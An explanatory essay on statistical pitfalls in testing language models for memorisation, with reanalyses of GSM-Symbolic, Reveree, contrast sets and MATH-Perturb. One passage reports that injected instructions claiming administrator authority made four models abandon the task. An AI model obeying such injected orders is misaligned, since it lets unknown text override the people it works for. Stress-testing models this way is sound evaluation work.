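Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of test questions. In Wang's comparisons between similar models, prediction noise was typically larger.

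A tester can measure prediction noise by running the original items twice and treating the second run as the changed version. If the model solves an item with probability *p*, the two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32% when *p* is 0.8. An unchanged rerun of the 200 items might give 20 disagreements, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. The tester could not then attribute all 34 differing results to the change, since 20 would have differed anyway. The 7-point drop would still need an explanation, because accuracy moved by only one point in the rerun.

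Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale. His two samples of an unchanged model showed no difference on average, as expected. The closest published counterpart he could find was a comparison of versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), samples the unmodified model twice for every prompt and compares each modified version with the average of the two samples, because an unusually poor answer used as the only reference had made every modified version look better.

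*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives another reason for the rerun. It found that different meaning-preserving changes to a prompt had largely equivalent effects, and suggests that these changes mostly act as sources of noise.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always give its most probable answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 51% of the time on the original item and 49% on the changed one would then always pass the first and always fail the second. He recommends scoring the model's probability for the right answer directly where it is available, and otherwise asking each question several times and averaging the results.

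### Testing only the items a model has solved

Testers looking for memorisation often change only the items that the model has already solved, since there is no success to explain on the others. This selection makes the score drop even if the change has no effect. A model that solves each of 100 items 80% of the time will solve about 80 of them on the first run, so its first-run score on those 80 is 100%. If it answers the same 80 again with nothing changed, it will solve about 64, and its score will fall by about 20 points to 80%.

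The size of this false drop depends on how reliable the model is on each item. If it solves half of the items every time and the other half 60% of the time, its overall accuracy is still 80%, but the rerun on the selected items gives 85%. If it solves every item always or never, the false drop disappears. In general, the expected drop is

1 − (average of *p*²) / (average of *p*),

where the averages cover all the items before selection.

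Selecting items with a correct original also discards the pairs where only the changed version was correct. In the table of 200 pairs, 174 items have a correct original, and 150 of those are also correct on the changed version. Accuracy drops by 14 points among these items, compared with 7 points in the full table. McNemar's test cannot work on the selected items because removing the ten gains makes one of its two counts zero.

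Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested language-model agents on reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does. The agents had to recover a secret string, called a flag, from 27 picoCTF competition programs and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. For each of three models, the researchers took challenges that model had solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions by hand, and ran the agent again. On picoCTF, success fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, it fell by 7.7 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 after either change. OpenAI's Codex lost 18.8 points after renaming and 12.5 after paraphrasing, and GPT-5 lost 30 and 25.

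Benkraouda and colleagues interpret a decline as a sign that the model relied on the altered name or description. But they also say that every solve rate comes from a single attempt, so they had no rerun of the unchanged challenges to compare with. An agent that solved the selected challenges 70% of the time on a second try would show the same 30-point drop as GPT-5 without any renaming.

Two other results in the paper make this explanation plausible. The three models solved 82% to 93% of the picoCTF challenges on the first run but 28% to 48% of those in NYU-CTF, so the solved NYU-CTF challenges probably include more lucky successes. The researchers also tested for memorisation by asking the models for the flags without giving them the programs. Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, but no model reproduced a complete flag from NYU-CTF, where the drops were largest.

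GPT-5's percentages fit a set of 20 NYU-CTF challenges, of which it failed six after renaming. If it also failed about six in a rerun of the unchanged challenges, renaming would have had no visible effect. If it solved all 20 in the rerun, six challenges would have been solved only without renaming and none only with it, giving an exact *p*-value of 0.03. If it failed one in the rerun that it had solved after renaming, the split would be six to one and the *p*-value 0.13.

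The paper's more cautious finding, that agents still solve most of the tasks they had solved before the changes, is much safer because selection tends to exaggerate the losses. The same reasoning supports its test of failed runs. Giving agents more money, more rounds or instructions to persist turned only 10% to 15% of the failures into successes, and an unchanged rerun would probably have succeeded on some of those too.

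A tester who wants to study only solved items can use one run to select them, then run both the original and the changed versions again. The comparison uses only the new runs, so lucky successes in the selection run cannot inflate the originals' score.

### How many pairs a 3-point drop requires

The number of independent pairs needed to detect a drop of size δ is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

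where *V* is the variance of the difference within a pair. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop that is really there. Miller works through a 3-point difference with *V* = 1/9 and gets 969 questions. His example assumes that the tester can score the model's probabilities, so there is no prediction noise.

| How the tester scores each item | *V* | Pairs needed for a 3-point drop |
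|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of the right answer | 0.11 | 969 |
| Average of ten answers | 0.14 | about 1,260 |
| One answer, 17% of pairs disagree as in the 200-pair example | 0.17 | about 1,480 |
| One answer, difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain | 0.44 | about 3,900 |

The second and fourth rows use Miller's assumptions about difficulty, so comparing them shows the gain from averaging. Wang gives a similar comparison for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two models solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance, and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and averaging together reduce the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

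With 200 pairs and a disagreement rate of 17%, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points. A true drop of 3 points would usually go unnoticed. If the test finds no significant drop, the confidence interval shows how large a drop is still consistent with the data. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so a tester who generates questions from templates needs more pairs.

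### Testing many models

If a tester applies the 5% standard to 20 models, none of them affected by the change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the results are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection against any false alarm. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counts the results with the *k* smallest *p*-values as significant.

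For example, five models might have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.016, 0.030 and 0.200, where 0.016 is the unrounded result for the 200 pairs. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, the first three under Holm, and the first four under Benjamini–Hochberg. With 20 models, the threshold for the smallest *p*-value would be 0.0025 under all three methods, and 0.016 could not pass Bonferroni or Holm.

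The Holm correction suits a study that names particular models as affected, because one false positive would be a false claim about a model. Długosz and colleagues use it across their models, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, uses it across 36 comparisons on each benchmark. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a screening study that can follow up its positive results. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* applied it to nine pairs of models with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference in seven.

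## The same problem with new names, numbers or wording

The best-known single-change test of language models uses grade-school arithmetic word problems. GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 such problems, appeared in 2021. By 2024 the strongest models solved about 95% of its 1,319 test questions, some of which had probably entered the models' training text. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in 100 of the test questions and found that most models did worse. They suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data. Other researchers have since disputed the paper's statistics, its choice of new numbers, and a further test that added irrelevant information to the problems.

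### Fifty versions of each question

One of the 100 questions is about a collection of 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. The model has to work out how many balls are in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers. They set the permitted values for each slot and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new sets of 100 questions. The researchers checked ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The rest of the wording and the method of solution stayed the same, so this is an invariance test.

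They tested 25 models. Four came from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The other 21 were smaller models that anyone can download. Each prompt showed the model eight solved problems before the new one.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers (average of 50 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
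| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |

The average score was lower on the new versions for 22 of the 25 models, though GPT-4o's barely changed. The other three, o1-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama3-8B, scored higher.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names alone and the numbers alone. With the original questions and the versions that changed both, these form a complete factorial design of the kind Fisher recommended. They published these results only as charts. When only the names changed, a model's original score was usually near the middle of its new scores. Changing only the numbers lowered the average score and widened the spread, and changing both lowered the average further.

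The paper offers contamination as one explanation for the higher scores on the original questions. It also proposes the hypothesis that language models do not reason logically at all, and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The contamination explanation could be correct even if this hypothesis is false, because a model might have memorised some of the famous questions and still solve unfamiliar ones by a general method.

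### How much of the drop could be chance

Part of the argument was that scores varied between sets that called for the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that chance would produce a gap of this size. If a model solves every question with the same probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(100*p*(1 − *p*)). For Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, that is 4.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 3.0 points, which is enough for the best and worst of 50 sets to usually lie about 13 points apart.

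The real spread is smaller than the formula gives because some templates are harder than others. If a model solves template *t* with probability *p*ₜ, the variance of its score is the sum of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) over the 100 templates. The variance is zero if the model solves each template either always or never.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the right standard is zero spread. They give the example of a student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, this student scores 10 every time, so it would be odd to describe each answer as a coin toss. In their view, a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the child in it is called. Ivanova and her co-authors don't count arithmetic slips as failures of reasoning, and point out that people make them too. The spread shows that the models were inconsistent,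 but a model that had the right method and sometimes failed to carry a digit would also be inconsistent. Inconsistency alone gives no reason to think that the models had an advantage on the original questions.

The drop itself has to be real, and the two groups tested this differently. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues asked whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from 88. Averaging 50 scores reduces the chance error to about half a point, so by that test the gap of 5.9 points is far larger than chance would explain. However, the 88% comes from a single set of 100 questions, and the model could have scored unusually well on that set by chance. Treated as a 51st set, it lies 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the others, and chance alone would put a set that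 far from the average about 8% of the time.

The reply on ICLR Blogposts allowed for the uncertainty in both scores. It tested each of the 25 models separately and found a significant drop in three and a significant rise in one. It then tested whether scores tended to drop across seven models, one from each family. The *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but do not accept them.

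The reply had only published totals, so it could not match each original question with its new versions. As with the 200 invented pairs earlier, an analysis that ignores the pairing can miss a real drop. Another result that needs explaining is that 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Every model answered the same 100 original questions, so these 22 drops are not independent pieces of evidence. If those questions happened to be easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would have done worse.

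### Larger numbers

The original numbers were probably easier. The template for the toy question allows totals of 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it could never have produced the original, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and her co-authors measured how often two of the models correctly added numbers of various lengths, then used the results to estimate how often each model would get all three sums in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with ranges that included the original values. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For a version of Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template, and the models did the additions as bare sums rather than within a word problem.

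Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection. They report that the new questions contain somewhat more three-digit answers, but that good models handle such numbers almost perfectly. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct for GSM8K questions and 98.3% for the new versions. This small difference matters more over a whole solution because errors accumulate. If a problem takes four calculations and one error makes the answer wrong, 0.989⁴ = 95.7% of GSM8K solutions would be free of arithmetic errors, compared with 0.983⁴ = 93.4% for the new versions, a gap of 2.3 points. Arithmetic could therefore account for a noticeable part of the model's 7.9-point drop, though on these figures not for most of it.

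The researchers also made the questions harder by adding conditions, such as a further price reduction after the 25th minute of a phone call. With two added conditions, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's stayed at about 94%. These drops are also weak evidence about memorisation, because each condition changes the method and adds calculations.

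Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 21 downloadable models on the questions, this time keeping the result for every question. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the new versions. The change was statistically significant for eight of them, but for only one, Microsoft's phi-2, after a Holm correction for testing 20 models.

Some of their scores differ widely from those in the original paper, which they suggest is because the model files have changed since 2024 or small details of the prompts differed. The largest differences may also come from data-entry errors in the original paper. It lists the same accuracy on the new questions, 25.6%, for the basic version of Gemma-7B and the version trained to follow instructions, although the two had scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. In the re-run, they scored 47.7% and 22.8% on the new questions. Four other pairs of models share figures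 in the same way, including the two versions of Llama3-8B, so it seems that one model's result was sometimes entered for both. If so, the largest drop in the original study, 24 points for the basic Gemma-7B, is probably due to such an error. Two of the four significant changes in the ICLR Blogposts reply, the drop for this model and the rise for the basic Llama3-8B, depend on the same doubtful entries.

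Długosz and colleagues then compared the numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the new versions. To allow for this, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy question scores 5.1. A version with 250 toys, of which 60 are blocks, 40 are animals and 30 are rings, scores 7.3. They added this score to their statistical model to separate the effect of a new version from the effect of larger numbers. For phi-2, each extra point multiplied the odds of success by 0.76. At that rate, a 60% chance of solving the original toy question would fall to about 46% on the larger version because of the larger numbers alone.

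When the calculation included number size, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant, though they did not disappear. For Phi-3.5-mini, a new version multiplied the odds of success by 0.33 before the adjustment and by 0.59 after it, so larger numbers explain about half of the effect on the logarithmic scale. For gemma-2b, the figure rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. A drop that loses significance after such a small change was already near the threshold, so the loss of significance is little evidence about its cause.

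### Five ways of asking the same questions

Długosz and colleagues changed the eight solved problems at the start of the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. One format reworded the solutions. Another divided each solution into what is given, what to find and how to solve it. In two more, the model wrote a short computer program, which the researchers then ran, so the model did no arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and then on the new versions, with one of the two program formats.

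| Model | First format | Reworded | Divided into parts | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 |
| gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 |

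Phi-2's 20-point drop persisted whenever the model wrote in prose and vanished when it wrote programs. Długosz and colleagues infer that it could set up the problems but had trouble calculating with larger numbers. This is their clearest case, and it shows how a large drop can have little to do with memorised questions. However, setting up and calculating may be less separate than this suggests. They cite a version of GSM8K with very large numbers on which models also made more reasoning mistakes, even when a program did the arithmetic.

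For gemma-2b, the drop persisted after rewording but disappeared in the format that lists the given quantities. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model struggles to track which number belongs to which object, and that the list helps. The scores fit this only loosely, because accuracy on the new versions rose by less than four points between the two formats, while accuracy on the originals fell by nine. The list may have disrupted whatever had helped the model with the familiar questions.

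Llama-3-8B did far worse on all questions in the two new prose formats and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues compare this to the difficulty people have doing two tasks at once, here solving a problem and following an unfamiliar layout.

The remaining two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, had drops that were significant only in the first format and remained so after the adjustment for number size. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these drops except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. Even so, gemma-2-9b can't have relied on stored answers for most of its score. When the prompt divided the solutions into parts, its accuracy on the new versions rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, close to its score on the originals, so it could evidently solve many new versions that it had failed in the first format. The reworded format left a gap of 5.5 points,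 which was too small to be significant with 100 original questions, but this does not prove that the difference had gone.

All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion adjustable numbers and date from 2024 or earlier. The re-run therefore weakens the general claim that *GSM-Symbolic* made about language models, but leaves a specific suspicion about two of them. It provides no new evidence about GPT-4o, whose score had not dropped in the original test.

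### An irrelevant clause

A second experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues had a much larger effect. They added to each question a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

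GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the renumbered questions to 63.1% with the added clause, o1-mini's from 94.5% to 66.0%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. These losses are too large to be due to chance, and the ICLR Blogposts reply found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the clause than on the original questions.

The dispute is about whether the clauses were irrelevant. People usually mention a detail because it matters, and someone who says that five kiwis were small may be hinting that they should not count. Another question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key leaves out the donation, but o1-preview subtracted it, as a careful person might. If a clause gives a sensible reader grounds for a different answer, the question no longer has the same right answer,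 and the comparison isn't an invariance test.

Ambiguity in the questions does not explain every mistake. One question gives the present prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The total at present prices is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question clearly asked about present prices. The researchers also tried adding eight solved problems to the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored, to show the models how to treat such remarks. Llama3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so ambiguity does not fully explain the smaller models' mistakes.

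An independent re-run in March 2026 tried to measure how much ambiguity mattered. Apple had not released the questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. On the full set, accuracy fell about as far as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the added clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant. On the 117 questions whose clauses it classified as irrelevant, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

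The re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current at the time of the original study. Its recovery on the filtered questions can't be due to two years of progress in language models, so the choice of clauses must have made the difference.

How far this counts against the original finding depends on the filter, which removed 88% of the questions. A second auditor, Claude Opus, would have kept 36% instead of 12%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.32. The drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor selected the questions, which is reassuring, but both auditors were language models of the same general kind as those being tested. If a model can easily dismiss a clause, it may well label it "truly irrelevant", and similar models will then easily ignore it. One clause that passed the filter, in a question about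 a later total, was that Luis took three unpaid days off in February. The kiwi clause is harder to dismiss, though most people would still answer 190. With 117 questions, the test could also have missed a true drop of 3 points.

Asking people to solve the excluded questions would help show whether those questions were ambiguous. If people also subtracted the small kiwis, the models' answers would be reasonable readings of unclear questions. If people nearly always ignored the clause, the filter would have removed real failures along with the ambiguous cases. Until someone runs this test, the 32-point loss for GPT-4o is best read as an upper limit on the effect of plainly irrelevant information, and a loss near zero as the effect when the irrelevance is obvious.

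### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Another test uses only small numbers. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) use a problem they first published in 2024 as "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. No number in the question is larger than 7, so the only arithmetic is adding 1 to a single digit.

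They made four versions with different values of *N* and *M* and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4, which had 60 attempts at each, was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another. If a model had the same 50% chance on both, its score over 60 attempts would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so random variation cannot explain a gap this large. The gap appeared both with prompts to think carefully and with prompts for only the answer.

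Low scores could still have come from trouble with family relations or with the wording, so Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (*N*), how many siblings Alice has (*N* + *M*), and how many girls there are in total (*M* + 1, as in the original question). The models answered all of these without the large swings. They could parse the sentence, tell who was a girl and do the sum, but on the original question they failed to combine these steps to see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

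This is stronger evidence than the drop in *GSM-Symbolic* because the controls remove the rival explanations one at a time. The outputs did not change with *M* as the correct answer does, so the models did not understand this problem in the testable sense. They may not have memorised the versions they got right, however, because any quirk that tied a number to a way of solving the problem would produce the same pattern, and four pairs of numbers are too few to identify it. The result also shows that success on one version can be worthless as evidence about the next.

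Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, did better on average. But the performance of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied a lot between versions of the sibling problem or related problems, some of which replace the family with friends or colleagues. The published problem has also become less useful over time. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on data from the problem, it went from zero to strong performance on all the versions. They suspect that some commercial models have had similar training, after comparing how models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on problems published before and after each model's release.

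### New wording and newer models

*GSM-Symbolic* keeps the wording of each question and changes its names and numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* uses the same 100 questions but keeps every number and makes six kinds of change that should not affect the answer: paraphrases, spelling errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences, longer padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. Each kind of change has five levels of severity. A program generated the changed questions, and automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. This left 4,473 questions, including some with no answer.

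For most kinds of change, severity depends on how much of the text is different. If two texts have *T* characters in total and *M* characters match in order, the size of the change is 1 − 2*M*/*T*. For example, if a 200-character question and its 200-character paraphrase have 120 matching characters, the size is 1 − 240/400 = 0.4. A model's collapse point is the first severity level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions. For a model that starts at 95%, that means below 76%.

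The study covered OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and a small downloadable model, phi4-mini. All four lost some accuracy, but the stronger ones still did well on paraphrases, spelling errors and new layouts. The irrelevant sentences and padding made gpt-4o-mini's accuracy collapse, while gemini-2.5-flash, a model of similar standing, handled them without trouble. A language model had checked that the added sentences were irrelevant, as in the re-run of the kiwi experiment, but passing that check does not guarantee that every model can ignore a sentence.

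All four models' performance collapsed when the added instructions conflicted with the task. This is weaker evidence about understanding than the other results. The milder instructions suggest a wrong operation, while the more severe ones claim an administrator's authority and order the model to do something else. A model that obeys such an order may still know how to solve the problem.

One test keeps the wording fixed and the other keeps the numbers fixed, so neither includes questions where both are new. In the invented four-cell example, only that combination revealed reliance on stored solutions. GSM1k tests this combination with newly written questions in the style of GSM8K.

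The nearest equivalent of these tests for program code is the reverse-engineering study described earlier, which covered Opus 4.7, Codex and GPT-5. The arithmetic tests cover few recent models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested on the renumbered questions and the ones with added clauses. That re-run used the renumbered questions as the baseline, so it did not measure whether Opus 4.6 does better on the originals. The newest models in the graded test of rewording are from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since these experiments.

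## Changes that should alter the answer

A wrong answer to a renumbered problem can come from memory, but it can also come from an arithmetic slip or a misread word. It is stronger evidence of memory when it matches the correct answer to the original problem. If the original asks how many 40-seat buses a school needs for 120 pupils, and the new version changes 120 to 250, the correct answer changes from 3 to 7. A model that answers 6 has probably dropped the remainder. A model that answers 3 has given the original answer, which nothing in the new question leads to.

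### Scoring the old answer separately

Suppose that a model with the rule gets the changed question right 90% of the time, and that one in twenty of its mistakes happens to match the old answer. Suppose also that a model that has memorised the original usually prints the old answer:

| Response to the changed item | Model with the rule | Model that memorised the original |
|---|---|---|
| New right answer | 90% | 10% |
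| Old answer | 0.5% | 80% |
| Any other mistake | 9.5% | 10% |

If memorisation and understanding are equally likely before the test, an old answer raises the probability of memorisation to over 99%, while any other wrong answer leaves it at about 51%. A tester who counted both simply as failures would arrive at 90% in either case, which is far too high when the wrong answer is not the old one.

The calculation depends on how rarely a model that has learned the rule would give the old answer by accident. On a yes-or-no question every mistake is the old answer, so scoring old answers separately from other mistakes adds nothing. A change from 120 to 130 pupils is a poor choice because dropping the remainder gives the old answer, 3. The tester can easily measure coincidence by comparing the model's mistakes with the old answers to unrelated items and counting the matches. That comparison won't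 catch a common slip that produces the old answer, so the tester has to look for such slips when choosing the change.

A model can also repeat the old method without repeating the old answer, for example by using plain division and answering 3.25 for 130 pupils. Testers can count these errors too if they work out beforehand what the old method would give on the changed item.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that people who build a language test should also edit some of its items slightly, in most cases so that the right answer changes. If *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between two inputs, a *contrast set* for the item *x* is any sample from

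{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *y*′ is the right answer to *x*′ and ε is a small number. In practice nobody computed a distance, and experts judged which edits were small. *Contrast consistency*, which came up earlier for pairs, works the same way for larger sets: the model has to get every member right, including the original.

One test item is the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders." The edited version is "They demanded talks with great urgency." The edit makes the phrase beginning with "with" modify "demanded" instead of "talks". A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, has to attach the phrase to the right word in each version.

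The researchers edited items from ten existing tests without looking at any particular model's errors. Most edits took one to three minutes. They then ran a strong model of the time on each test, and scores were lower on the edited items in all ten. Six of the results follow, in percent. The tests use different measures, some of which give partial credit.

| Test | Original items | Edited items | Every member right |
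|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: questions about quantities in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

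The parser's result is the most revealing, because it got both sentences of a pair right only 17.3% of the time. Choosing at random between the two plausible words would get both right 25% of the time. If the parser's successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8% of pairs. Being right on one version therefore made it less likely to be right on the other. This happens when a program favours "demanded" or "talks" regardless of the rest of the phrase, and Gardner and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A score on ordinary sentences would be unlikely to reveal this, since few test sets contain the same three words twice with different endings.

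The model might have scored lower on the edited items because they were harder. To check, the researchers who had not written the edits answered about 100 pairs from each of four tests. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, while the model lost 9.6 points. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. The model lost 15.1 points there, so almost half of its drop may reflect harder or less clear questions.

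Consistency also falls as sets grow. A model that gets each item right 80% of the time, independently, is consistent on 64% of two-item sets and 33% of five-item sets, so you can't use the column of consistency scores to rank the tests. Gardner and colleagues add that a contrast set has only "negative predictive power", meaning it can show that a model departs from the true dependence near an item but can't confirm that the model follows it.

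### When the old method stops working

Gardner and colleagues used models from 2020 or earlier and trained each one on the training items that came with its test. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger language models and to competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection, and wrote two edited versions of each, one simple and one hard. Both edits change the answer while changing little of the text, but the original method of solution still works after the simple edit and no longer works after the hard one.

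In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table, three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned correctly that the three must be sitting consecutively, but then gave the old answer of 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and the researchers attribute 30% of its mistakes to this error.

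The table gives accuracy for eight of the 18 models, and how many of each model's wrong answers on the hard edits were correct for the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answer among errors on hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
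| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 13 of 92 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 14 of 263 |

The drop on the hard edits doesn't by itself show that models misapply old methods. The editors deliberately made these problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or choosing numbers too large for trial and error, so a model with no memory of the originals would also have done worse.

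The errors are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 from each model and estimated that using the original problem's method or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few errors, the first figure is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 64%, and the second with 9% to 49%. The judgement is also partly subjective. In another hard edit, the original problem asks for all integers that solve an equation, and the edited version asks for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the solutions 10 and 13 and reported both. The researchers count this as recall of the original question, but "find all solutions" is such a common request that a model could make the same mistake without having seen this problem before.

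Counting exact repetitions of the old answer needs no such judgement. Each of the 18 models gave between 5 and 18 old answers on the 279 hard edits. These repetitions make up as much as 16% of errors among the stronger models, compared with 3% to 7% for most of the small ones, mainly because the stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Google's small Gemma 2 9B printed the same response to both versions in one case. In all the other cases, the models wrote out new working that ended at the old answer, which suggests that they were carrying over assumptions more than retrieving text.

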